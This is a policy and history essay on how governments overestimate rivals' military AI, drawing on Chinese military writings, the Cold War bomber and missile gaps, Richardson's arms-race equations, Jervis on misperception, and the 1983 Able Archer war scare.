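The high hopes that China's armed forces have for AI are well documented, because Chinese officers write about it so much. Takagi (2025) read the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* Of these, 132 discussed military AI. Forty dealt with helping commanders make decisions, by far the use discussed most often.

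Some of the articles claim that language models will first advise commanders, then write whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions on the battlefield. As evidence that AI will probably surpass most commanders, they cite its outscoring 90 percent of the people who take the US bar exam. This mistakes a demonstration for a military capability, because an exam candidate does not face an enemy who is trying to hide the facts.

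Chinese specialists have published much less favourable assessments of China's military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on 59 that discuss obstacles. Their writers include PLA officers, defence engineers and academics.

| What *PLA Daily* writers expect | What Chinese specialists report |
|---|---|
| Language models will write operational plans and later direct battles | China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it lacks combat data, and some military records exist only on paper |
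| Swarms of unmanned weapons will form a collective intelligence | Jamming disrupts data links, and a swarm needs a more complex network than a single drone |
| AI will give a fast and accurate picture of the battlefield | Chinese sensors trail the best foreign ones, and the PLA struggles to combine radar, sonar and other data |
| Unmanned weapons will attack ships from the deep sea and overturn naval warfare | Underwater vehicles can hardly communicate over long distances |

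The specialists also complain that China has weak standards for testing military AI, and that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers, though Bresnick thinks this may be overstated.

The two groups differ less than they appear to in the table. Bresnick chose the 59 papers because they discuss obstacles, so they cannot be used to measure how common such doubts are. Many of their authors are also hopeful about AI in the long run. The *PLA Daily* articles also warn of unmanned weapons running out of control, biased training data and enemies who tamper with that data. Takagi concludes that the PLA knows it may be overestimating AI but is continuing anyway because it expects AI to create new forms of war.

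One *PLA Daily* article defends this bet by comparing it to London's switch from horses to cars in the early twentieth century, which ended the problem of manure from the city's 300,000 horses. But Lindsay, writing about the same change, notes that cars needed roads, repair shops and petrol stations. The military equivalents are data, sensors and communications, which the PLA lacks.

Takagi's own historical examples include both a failed and a successful prediction about a new weapon. In the 1920s the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and his followers argued that bombing could win a war by itself, and the Second World War proved them wrong. German officers of the same decade built a theory of war partly around the still primitive tank, and in 1940 they beat a French army that had more and better tanks. An observer in 1925 would have struggled to tell which group was overrating its weapon.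 Many PLA writers probably overrate how soon AI will transform war, but there is less sign that they overrate what the PLA can do with it today.

Most of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's sample believe that the United States is ahead in military AI, while American experts increasingly fear that China is. They cannot both be right about the same measure. They may be comparing different things, such as research in one country and weapons in service in the other, but each side is also likely overestimating the other's systems.

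### The bomber gap

Historians have checked American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s against once-secret records and found very large errors. They cannot yet do this for estimates of Chinese or American military AI.

At a Moscow air display in 1955, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten M-4 Bison jet bombers around the reviewing stand in different formations, so that observers thought they had seen at least 20. The ten were probably every Bison in existence. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, analysts assumed that there could be up to 40 in total, because some of any air force's planes are always out of service. This was an ordinary analytical rule, but it multiplied the error that the trick had caused.

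An American estimate from 1954 projected that the Soviets would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 a new estimate predicted 700 heavy bombers, made up of 400 Bison jets and 300 propeller-driven Bears. Its drafters acknowledged that they lacked the evidence for a confident figure. They relied partly on their own judgement of what Soviet leaders would think they needed, and they assumed that those leaders would rely mainly on bombers until the end of the decade. But the Soviets soon concentrated on missiles. They built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in long-range service.

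The air display also affected spending, though the argument over how many bombers to build had begun years earlier. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, notes that in January 1948 a presidential commission had already asked for 120 more bombers than President Truman wanted. The push to build more became much stronger after the 1955 display.

Photographs began to reveal the error the following summer. Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, American U-2 spy planes made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. The US Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers, according to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. The Cold War Museum's *Seeking Answers* reports that the U-2s photographed nine long-range bomber bases and that the pictures showed no Bisons at any of them.

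The official forecasts took longer to come down. A White House paper by the president's son, *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, compares the estimates of 1957 and 1958. The 1957 forecast for 1960 was still 400 to 600 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers, and the 1958 forecast was only 100 to 200. But the 1958 estimate also exaggerated another threat, with a forecast that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by 1962.

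### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik in October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then exaggerated the country's progress, announcing in February 1959 that it had organised mass production of ICBMs. That June, CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact.

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, compares American agencies' 1960 estimates of Soviet ICBMs. The Air Force expected about 200 by mid-1961, the Army and Navy expected about 50, and the CIA's figure fell in between.

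| American forecast | Number forecast | What the Soviets had |
|---|---|---|
| Bison bombers by mid-1959 (made in 1956) | 400 | Fewer than 100 |
| Bear bombers by mid-1959 (made in 1956) | 300 | About 100 |
| ICBMs by mid-1961, Air Force (made in 1960) | About 200 | Four deployed first-generation launchers |
| ICBMs by mid-1961, Army and Navy (made in 1960) | About 50 | Four deployed first-generation launchers |

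To disprove the missile gap, analysts had to show that the Soviets were not hiding missiles anywhere in a vast country. U-2 flights had covered too little of it, and President Eisenhower had stopped them for 16 months during the controversy, partly because he hoped for an arms agreement. In August 1960, the first fully successful Corona spy satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

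That September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the intelligence agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, estimating about 50 in mid-1961 and about 250 by mid-1963. Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that Air Force generals could keep arguing the worst case until a satellite mission in late 1961 showed that the unexplored parts of Siberia were not full of ICBMs.

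Daniel Ellsberg, a former government adviser quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wrote that the 1961 estimate found "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs, against about 40 American ones. The published text of the estimate gives a range of 10 to 25. Ellsberg's figure does match a later American estimate, in the Office of the Historian's collection, that the Soviets deployed their first-generation missile on only four launchers.

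The cost of the false estimates is harder to determine. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, and that it had no sound basis for choosing among them until the estimate was corrected in 1961. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) adds that the missile gap helped set patterns of arms racing that lasted beyond the Cold War. But the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and gives more weight to the shock of the Soviet missile and space programmes. The CIA had its own reputation to protect, but the argument is plausible. Americans knew about Sputnik without reading secret estimates, and spending would probably have risen somewhat anyway.

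### Who gains from a high estimate

The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet bomber and missile force, and it produced the highest estimates. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and produced the lowest. Bird and Bird conclude that the services took positions that matched their beliefs about how each forecast would affect their budgets. Opposition politicians wanted to discredit Eisenhower, and leaks of secret estimates helped them.

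Self-interest only partly explains the overestimates. The Army and Navy had good reason to guess low, but their estimates were still more than ten times too high because they too had very little evidence. Secrecy and Khrushchev's boasts misled everyone, and competition for money then helped determine how much each agency overestimated.

Similar incentives exist in military AI. McFaul and colleagues found that 1,560 organisations won at least one AI-related contract from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, and all of them have something to gain if Chinese leaders believe that the United States is ahead. In the United States, CSET examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same years and argues that American leaders should respond to China's fast prototyping by reforming military purchasing and funding a wider range of research. Those may be good ideas, and CSET is clear that the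 requests show Chinese priorities and ambitions. But a hurried reader could easily mistake what the PLA wants for what it has, and an official who wants a bigger budget has no reason to correct the mistake.

A false estimate of military AI could also last longer than the belief in a missile gap did. Satellite images could settle an argument about launchers because launchers are large and stay in one place, but they cannot show how often a targeting program makes errors.

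### Richardson's arms-race model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, described arms races with a pair of equations that can show how overestimation might affect spending. Let x and y be the amounts that two rivals spend on military AI, and let m be the fraction by which each overestimates the other:

dx/dt = k(1 + m)y − ax + g

dy/dt = k(1 + m)x − ay + g

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which a country's spending changes. The first term on the right raises spending in response to the rival, and k measures how strongly. The second term lowers it, because the financial burden grows as a country spends more. The constant g covers pressures that do not depend on the rival's forces, such as an old grievance or a domestic lobby.

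Spending comes to rest when both speeds are zero. Since the two countries here are identical, they settle at the same level:

x = y = g / (a − k(1 + m))

This example uses the illustrative values a = 1, k = 0.8 and g = 1, which do not come from any real arms race. If both sides see each other accurately, m is 0 and each side's spending settles at 1/0.2, or 5. If each overestimates the other by 20 percent, m is 0.2 and each side's spending settles at 1/0.04, or 25. That error makes spending five times as high because each side's extra spending gives the other more to overestimate. At m = 0.25, the reaction to the rival exactly offsets the restraining effect of cost, so spending never settles. Two equal rivals would then each add one unit in every period indefinitely, and with a larger m the increases would grow.

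A country can also end up spending more because its rival overestimates, even when its own estimates are accurate. If the first country overestimates by 20 percent and the second sees accurately, the first country's spending settles at about 8.4 and the second's at about 7.8, both well above 5. Better intelligence in only one country helps but cannot end the race.

However, the fivefold increase depends heavily on k. If k is 0.4 instead of 0.8, the same 20 percent error raises spending only from about 1.67 to 1.92. Overestimation therefore raises spending most when rivals already react strongly to each other. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) suggests that AI may make rivals react this strongly, because policymakers treat any lag as total defeat. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 and still thought its navy useful.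 The article suggests that leaders would be unlikely to accept a similar ratio in AI.

Even a dangerous overestimate takes time to do damage. If both sides start at 5 and begin to overestimate by 20 percent, they reach only about 11.6 after ten periods, so they have a chance to find the mistake before they get near 25.

The 1950s show why the model should not be taken literally. The forecast of 700 Soviet heavy bombers was at least 3.5 times the real figure. That makes m at least 2.5, ten times the level at which spending in the example never settles. Yet American spending did not grow without limit. Analysts cut their bomber forecasts within about two years, and the Soviets turned to missiles instead of matching the American bomber fleet.

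Richardson's equations leave out both kinds of adjustment. They hold m constant, so governments never learn, and they include no budget ceiling, third country, new weapons or negotiations. They also treat each government as reacting without considering how its rival will respond. Spending is an especially doubtful measure of strength in AI, because a large budget can buy software that does not work.

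### When a high estimate does not raise spending

The Chinese officers who feared falling permanently behind in AI called for more effort. A government that thinks its rival is far ahead might instead give up trying to match it. In Richardson's terms, its k would fall as the gap grew, and a bluff like Khrushchev's could save both sides money. Giving up seems more likely in countries that could not afford the race anyway.

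A country that overestimates a rival's military AI may look for a cheaper way to counter it than building its own. When air forces relied on bombers, their opponents developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. AI Frontiers reports that in recent wargames the PLA has practised ways to "break intelligence", or deceive the other side's AI. If a machine-learning system is easy to fool, an opponent might spend far less on decoys and false data than the owner spent on the system. Overestimation would then still affect what the opponent buys without leading it to copy every programme, and total spending could be lower.

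High expectations of AI can also make militaries more careful. Horowitz points out that armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control. One of the main obstacles to adopting AI in the American military is the fear that nobody can fully validate it in critical systems. A belief that AI is very powerful could strengthen that caution, particularly around nuclear weapons. But caution does not necessarily reduce spending. Most of the Chinese experts Bresnick cites think that emerging technologies such as AI could encourage arms races and pre-emptive strikes, but still want China to develop them.

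A race that began from a mistaken belief may still have been a reasonable choice at the time. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. They did not know that Hitler had decided in June 1942 against an all-out effort. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that they were right to go ahead with such limited intelligence, but it calls for better intelligence and more skepticism toward alarming claims before another race begins.

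Governments can also underestimate their rivals. When American analysts lowered their estimate of the Soviet ICBM threat in September 1961, they acknowledged that the Soviets wanted more medium-range missiles, mostly for use against Europe, than previously thought. DeepSeek's R1 was better than Americans had expected of Chinese AI. Sceptics of the technology have also had to adjust. In 2023 Lindsay joked that war at machine speed was ten years away and always would be. Three years later, in the war with Iran, American forces used AI to help them follow hundreds of thousands of moving parts and struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. One military analysis called this a "90-second war", according to AI Frontiers.

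In the illustrative model, rivals who underestimate each other by 20 percent settle at a spending level of about 2.8, compared with 5 when their estimates are accurate. They save money until a war or a surprising new system reveals the error, and then they have to raise spending by more, probably in a hurry.

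## Why states overestimate how far a rival's AI is aimed at them

A government can judge correctly how well a rival's military AI works and still be wrong about whom it is aimed at. Armed forces buy similar software to watch a border, to prepare for war with a neighbour, to save analysts' time, or because a supplier lobbied well. A government that looks only at what the software could do to its own forces will tend to overlook the other reasons a rival might have for buying it.

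The claim that states overestimate how far a rival's AI is aimed at them rests mostly on theory and Cold War history. Chinese writings show directly that experts in China fear American military AI. It is much harder to show that they are mistaken, and some evidence suggests they are partly right.

### How harm comes to look deliberate

Jervis's "Hypotheses on Misperception" (1968) lists 14 ways in which decision-makers tend to misread other states. For example, governments tend to assume that any action that injures or threatens them was meant to do so. They also see a rival's behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Together, these habits lead governments to exaggerate how far another state's actions are directed at them, and to give too little weight to accidents, domestic politics and quarrels with third countries.

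Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976, new edition 2017) has a chapter called "Overestimating One's Importance as Influence or Target". A Chinese review of the book, *不确定的建议的价值* (2022), sums up the chapter as saying that we think we caused the parts of others' behaviour we like and are the target of the parts we dislike. Suppose the PLA drops an AI programme soon after Washington tightens its chip controls. American officials will probably credit the controls, even if the software failed its trials. If the PLA then starts a new programme, the same officials will try to work out which American target it is meant for.

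Jervis attributed this partly to vanity, but also to ignorance. A government knows its own dealings with a rival in detail but little about what else went into the rival's decision. It sees the finished policy without the bargaining, misunderstandings and ignored instructions behind it, and constructs a rational explanation. Officials do this even though they know such an explanation would not fit their own government's policies.

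Training may strengthen the habit. In an experiment Jervis cites, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. The experiment could not show which group saw the pictures more accurately. An intelligence analyst who has studied missile threats for 20 years may likewise be quicker to see a threat, whether or not one exists.

Bombing early in the Second World War shows how accidental damage can look deliberate. For the first 18 months, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to limit what their bombers attacked. Each knew the limits it had set and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly assumed that the other side understood them. Neither air force could bomb as accurately as it believed, so neither government realised how much damage it was doing outside its chosen targets, and the people being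 bombed could not easily tell a miss from a deliberate attack.

Jervis thought that leaders wrongly suspect hostile plans more often than real aggressors lull them into feeling safe. He based this on his reading of history and did not count cases, so his hypotheses identify a likely error but don't show how common it is. Historians may also write more about dramatic misunderstandings than about suspicions that proved correct.

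### From a truck-finding program to a suspected target

Suppose the United States buys a program that finds large trucks in satellite photographs, and a Chinese analyst reads the contract notice. The analyst first asks what the program could do to China, which carries some of its nuclear missiles on trucks. The analyst knows a lot about those missiles but much less about the Pentagon's worries over North Korean launchers or Russian supply convoys. China's missiles are therefore the easiest target to imagine in detail, which can make them seem the most likely one.

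The notice probably will not settle who the target is, because engineers can retrain the same program for use somewhere else. Developers of such general-purpose systems rarely name a target, and they may not have one in mind. The analyst therefore has to assume a target, and is likely to choose China.

American officials may see no need to explain the truck-finding program, because governments in the spiral model assume that others can see their peaceful intentions. Jervis gives the example of Sanderson, a former senior official at the British Foreign Office, who wrote in 1907 that to foreigners the British Empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe", with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without a scream. Few other Englishmen could believe that anyone saw them that way. A rival may suspect concealment if the Pentagon says nothing about the program,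 and may suspect a cover story if it mentions disaster relief.

The analyst is also likely to see a single plan where there are several. The company may have built the program to win a contract, and the Air Force may have bought it to protect its budget from the Army. In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin tried to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands kept provoking each other. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other's were carrying out official policy. Chinese writers who treated AlphaGo as a sign of American national strength made a similar assumption.

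AI adds new ways for accidents to happen. A drone whose navigation software fails may circle a Chinese warship for an hour, and the ship's captain will suspect a deliberate probe. The drone's owner may not know why it did this, or even that it did, much as the air forces of 1940 did not know where their bombs were landing.

### Chinese fears for the nuclear deterrent

China has about 620 nuclear warheads, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). China promises never to use them first, so its deterrent depends on enough of them surviving an attack. Chinese experts fear that American AI will help find and destroy them.

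*Fear of False Negatives* (2018), by Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, drew on a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings by universities, defence companies and military institutes. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that the writings focused mainly on false negatives, meaning real attacks that a warning system misses. American military analysts did not share this emphasis. The focus on missed attacks may reflect an expectation that someone will try to disarm China, but engineers trying to improve a sensor would also worry about them.

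*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University that makes the argument in more detail. They argue that AI could cause trouble just by weakening the belief that China could retaliate, even if it could not find every Chinese missile. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers had already increased Chinese and Russian concern. If stealthy uncrewed weapons could then attack the launchers at low risk, an attacker would have a new option and leaders on both sides would feel more pressure to strike first.

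Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, explains that more recent Chinese writers also fear that American AI surveillance could locate launch facilities on land and at sea, and that better early warning would help American missile defences stop any missiles that survived an attack. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* adds cyberattacks that could paralyse nuclear weapons systems, and drone swarms. An article in *PLA Daily* warned that swarms could give an enemy "unilaterally assured destruction", a play on the Cold War term "mutually assured destruction".

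Chinese experts do not all agree. Some cited by the Jamestown Foundation point out that drones with conventional explosives can do little damage to a reinforced silo, and that oceans and mountain caves are hard to search. Chen and Zhu themselves thought that better reconnaissance could give mistrustful governments more credible information, and that hardening the silos would help. Saalman also notes that much of the Chinese analysis draws on Western writing. An American who reads these articles to learn what China fears may therefore be reading partly American ideas, and articles that cite the same Western reports should not be counted as independent assessments.

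American conduct gives the Chinese fears some support:

- **The hunt for mobile missiles.** FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from a Philadelphia research institute, finds that the United States, China and Russia all use this mission as a showcase for bringing AI into their kill chains.
- **Sabotage of another country's nuclear programme.** Chinese experts cite the cyberattacks that the Bush and Obama administrations directed at North Korea's nuclear weapons programme.
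- **Missile defence.** China sees Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, as an attempt to gain "absolute security", according to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from a Washington research institute.

This evidence does not prove that the United States plans to disarm China. The sabotage shows that American leaders were willing to attack a nuclear programme in peacetime, but they chose a much weaker country still building its arsenal. FPRI finds that the missile hunt is meant both to destroy missiles that could do harm and to avoid falling behind rivals in military technology. The second motive would lead the Pentagon to buy some of the same software even if it had no particular missiles in mind.

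Declared policy does little to show a state how far a rival's AI is aimed at it. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this did not limit either side's search for the other's launchers. The United States published no nuclear posture review in 2025, as Saalman notes, so Chinese analysts had less official language to compare with its programmes.

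One of the Chinese complaints looks more like target overestimation. Chinese analysts count AI in American nuclear command systems as a threat to China's ability to retaliate. But many of the uses Saalman lists in American nuclear forces are for diagnostics, maintenance, planning and stockpile upkeep. A program that predicts when a B-52 bomber will need a new part helps the bomber fly, and would do so even if China were not an adversary.

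### How much a build-up should prove

Bayes's rule, the formula behind the earlier example of the greedy rival, also shows how far a government can go wrong by overlooking a rival's other reasons. Suppose it again starts with a 0.2 probability that its rival is aggressive, but is now certain that an aggressive rival would arm. Let q be the probability that a frightened but peaceful state would arm too. After the government sees the rival arm, its belief that the rival is aggressive should be

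0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q).

An observer who thinks q is 0.8 ends up with a belief of only about 0.24 that the rival is aggressive, while one who thinks q is 0.1 reaches about 0.71. They began with the same suspicion and saw the same purchase, but they now disagree about whether the rival is probably peaceful or probably aggressive.

An observer could underestimate q, the chance that a peaceful state buys military AI, just by forgetting some of the rival's motives, even if it assumes nothing false about the purchase itself. Say that a peaceful state has a 1/2 chance of buying because it fears the observer, a 2/5 chance because it fears a third country, and a 1/3 chance because companies at home lobby for it. If these are independent, the chance that none of them applies is 1/2 × 3/5 × 2/3, or 1/5, so q is 0.8. An observer who thinks only of the lobbyists will put q at 1/3 and the chance that the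 rival is hostile at about 0.43, nearly twice the correct figure.

Further purchases widen the gap. If the rival starts a second programme and both observers treat it as independent evidence, the observer who thinks q is 0.8 moves to about 0.28 and the one who thinks it is 0.1 moves to about 0.96. Observers of military AI can easily count the same evidence repeatedly, because one budget decision can produce dozens of contract notices, and a peaceful government might have made the same decision.

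### RYAN: a computer model of the enemy

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began using a computer model to judge whether the United States might attack. The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government partly declassified in 2015. The board calls the model VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack".

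The model reportedly held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, based on what the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. Specialists had designed it by hand, without machine learning. It set total US power at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against that. The KGB considered 60 safe and 70 comfortable. Below 40, the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

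KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. They therefore treated their model's measure of power as a warning about American intentions. The model made no allowance for a United States that was much stronger but did not want a war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that the numbers appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. But it found no evidence that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had tied the model to its war plans, and it could not tell how much the scores influenced the Politburo's thinking.

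The KGB also looked for signs of an attack. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, launched this effort, usually known as RYAN, at a conference of senior KGB officers in May 1981. In a February 1983 telegram, the KGB told its London station to watch blood banks, possible shelters, and the heads of churches and banks. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, uses records of the Stasi, the East German security service, to show how the list later grew to 292 indicators, with the White House parking lot among the places to watch.

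Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described RYAN as a vicious circle. Officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Their reports then alarmed Moscow, which asked for more.

Many of the indicators, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle in large numbers, reflected how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would itself have prepared for war. The KGB and the Stasi also had good agents inside NATO headquarters, who supplied details of how NATO planned to manage a crisis. These arrangements were meant to warn of a Soviet attack in time to defend against it, but Soviet and East German intelligence decided that NATO could use them equally well to launch an attack. By that reasoning, almost any step NATO took to protect itself would count as evidence that it was preparing to attack.

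Some of the fear came from overestimating a missile's range. In late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Their range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow. Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500 kilometres, and the Soviets calculated that they might have only about eight minutes' warning. The overestimate made it easier to believe that the Americans had built the missile to kill the Soviet leadership.

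### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its officers practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise added a new message format, a move to an alternate war headquarters, and some American aircraft taxiing out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Several of these activities were on the lists of warning signs that the KGB was compiling.

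During the exercise the Soviets took military and intelligence steps that American analysts had seen only in real crises. They placed air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Gordievsky wrote that on 8 or 9 November, Moscow sent its stations in Western Europe an urgent telegram reporting an alert at American bases that had not happened. The telegram implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. At least some Soviet leaders worried that the exercise was cover for attack preparations, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington institute that publishes declassified records, reports that the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned shortly afterwards that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment.

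In two 1984 estimates, American intelligence concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war and that their statements to the contrary were propaganda. By treating Soviet alarm mainly as a campaign to influence the West, American analysts may have overestimated how far it was aimed at them. In March 1984 President Reagan asked the American ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were making propaganda. The National Security Archive concludes from the records that the answer was "both".

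In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found the earlier estimates far too confident. It judged that key Soviet leaders had been genuinely afraid, and that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The NATO officers in charge of the exercise had noticed unusual Soviet alerts and done nothing. The board thought they had made the right decision, but by instinct, because nobody had told them what the alerts might mean.

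How close the two sides came to war is still in dispute. Benjamin Fischer's study for the CIA (1997) judged that the Soviet fears were closer to genuine than to propaganda. Later, after reading the Stasi records, Fischer wrote that the stark tone of Gordievsky's material had "mesmerized" most commentators, Fischer included, and that a more balanced interpretation was now possible. The records that Schaefer and colleagues assembled give several reasons for doubt:

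- In 1981 Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war".
- In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason.
- Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, and his officers considered the search for warning signs a burdensome waste of time.
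- The last chairman of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, later called RYAN "a sort of window dressing".

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board does mention an intelligence report that many Soviet officials of the period had discussed a desperate pre-emptive strike. But much of the board's section on Able Archer is still secret, and historians do not have the KGB's RYAN report for November 1983. The available records are good evidence that some Soviet leaders feared an attack, but much weaker evidence that anyone was close to ordering a pre-emptive strike.

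The Soviets were right that a surprise attack could have done them enormous damage. None of their long-range bombers stood ready for immediate take-off, and only about 15 to 18 percent of their missile submarines were at sea. They knew from a spy ring in the US Navy how well the Americans could track those submarines. American simulations later suggested that after such an attack, the Soviets could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. But they were wrong to treat this vulnerability as evidence that the United States wanted to exploit it.

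### When a rival really is taking aim

Some rivals do design systems to use against each other, and a government that dismisses every warning as paranoia can suffer badly for it. Jervis points out in *War and Misperception* that both overestimates and underestimates of hostility have led to war. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break out into the Atlantic, and the ships' course was consistent with that, but also with the invasion that followed.

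Parts of the current competition are also aimed directly at a rival. According to a study that Yuan quotes, China has placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, aiming eventually to track American submarines around the world. Chinese analysts have also discussed using cheap underwater drones to watch the narrow passages that missile submarines must travel through. Army Recognition's *China claims artificial intelligence breakthrough threatening the stealth of US nuclear submarines* describes Chinese plans for a detection network that would learn by itself. An American admiral would have good reason to think that these systems are meant to find American submarines.

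Chinese planners have good reasons to worry too. CSIS modelled an American strike on China's nuclear forces and expects that none of China's missile silos would currently survive. Even in the 2030s, with a larger Chinese force on high alert, an attack might leave at most 22 mobile launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. These results depend on assumptions about how often American sensors would detect the launchers. CSIS still considers such an attack very difficult, because the United States would have to keep about half its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia and its aircraft might not control the sky. But fears of being specifically targeted can be correct. Israel says that it destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers in 2025, a third of Iran's force, after years of intelligence work aimed specifically at Iran.

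A government might also reasonably prepare for an attack it thinks unlikely. Jervis accepted that leaders who overestimate hostility would not always do better by correcting themselves, because being caught unprepared and arming unnecessarily are not equally harmful. In the earlier example, the better-informed observer puts the chance of an aggressive rival at 0.24. Preparing is then worthwhile if being caught unprepared would be more than about 3.2 times as bad as an unnecessary arms race (0.76 divided by 0.24). Many leaders would think it was that bad if nuclear forces were at risk. If the chance is put at 0.71, preparing is worthwhile even if being caught unprepared would be only half as bad as the race.

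This calculation can justify sensible precautions such as hardening silos or moving submarines, but it should count the danger of frightening the rival among the harms of the race. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended that American analysts reason in a similar way, by setting out each major explanation of a rival's behaviour, estimating how likely it is, and then asking what would happen if they wrongly rejected it. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought that Soviet alarm was probably propaganda. The possibility that it was real still deserved attention, because wrongly dismissing it could have helped to start a nuclear war.

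To tell justified fear from misperception, a government needs evidence that fits one explanation better than the other. Jervis observed that people often treat facts as proof of their theory when those facts fit a rival theory equally well. The American truck-finding program is an example.

| What a Chinese analyst learns | If the program is meant for China | If it is meant for another use |
|---|---|---|
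| The Pentagon has bought software that recognises trucks | Expected | Expected |
| American officials will not discuss its targets | Expected | Also likely, since armed forces keep most targets secret |
| Engineers trained it on pictures of Chinese missile launchers and the roads near their bases | Expected | Unlikely |
| Crews practise sending its results to weapons that can reach those bases | Expected | Unlikely |
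| The Pentagon keeps expanding it after the third country it was supposedly for has given up its missiles | Expected | Less likely |

The first two facts are the easiest to learn but prove almost nothing. The training pictures would be far more informative, but an outsider would probably need a spy or a leak to see them. RYAN had the same weakness. The KGB and the Stasi wanted documents recording a decision for war, but had no agents who could get them, so they relied on things people could see and count.

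Even proof that the Pentagon designed the program to find Chinese launchers would not show that it intended to attack first. It might be preparing to destroy them only if China began a nuclear war. The kind of missile defence a country builds can be better evidence of its intentions. Short-range interceptors around American missile silos would protect the United States' ability to retaliate, but not its cities. A country planning to strike first would have more use for a nationwide shield, which might stop the few missiles that its attack had missed. This is one reason Golden Dome worries China more than a few interceptors around silos in Montana would.

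## Pressure to improve and field machine learning faster

A government that thinks a rival's AI is ahead, or catching up, can buy more systems and field the ones it has sooner. The best direct evidence that leaders feel pressure to hurry is the AI strategy that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued in January 2026. The effect of haste on safety is harder to observe because armed forces rarely publish their test results, so the argument that haste makes AI less safe rests mostly on game theory and the history of other weapons.

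### What changes when a military is in a hurry

Hegseth's strategy is a six-page memo to the leaders of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth wrote that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He told officials to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system does what people want.

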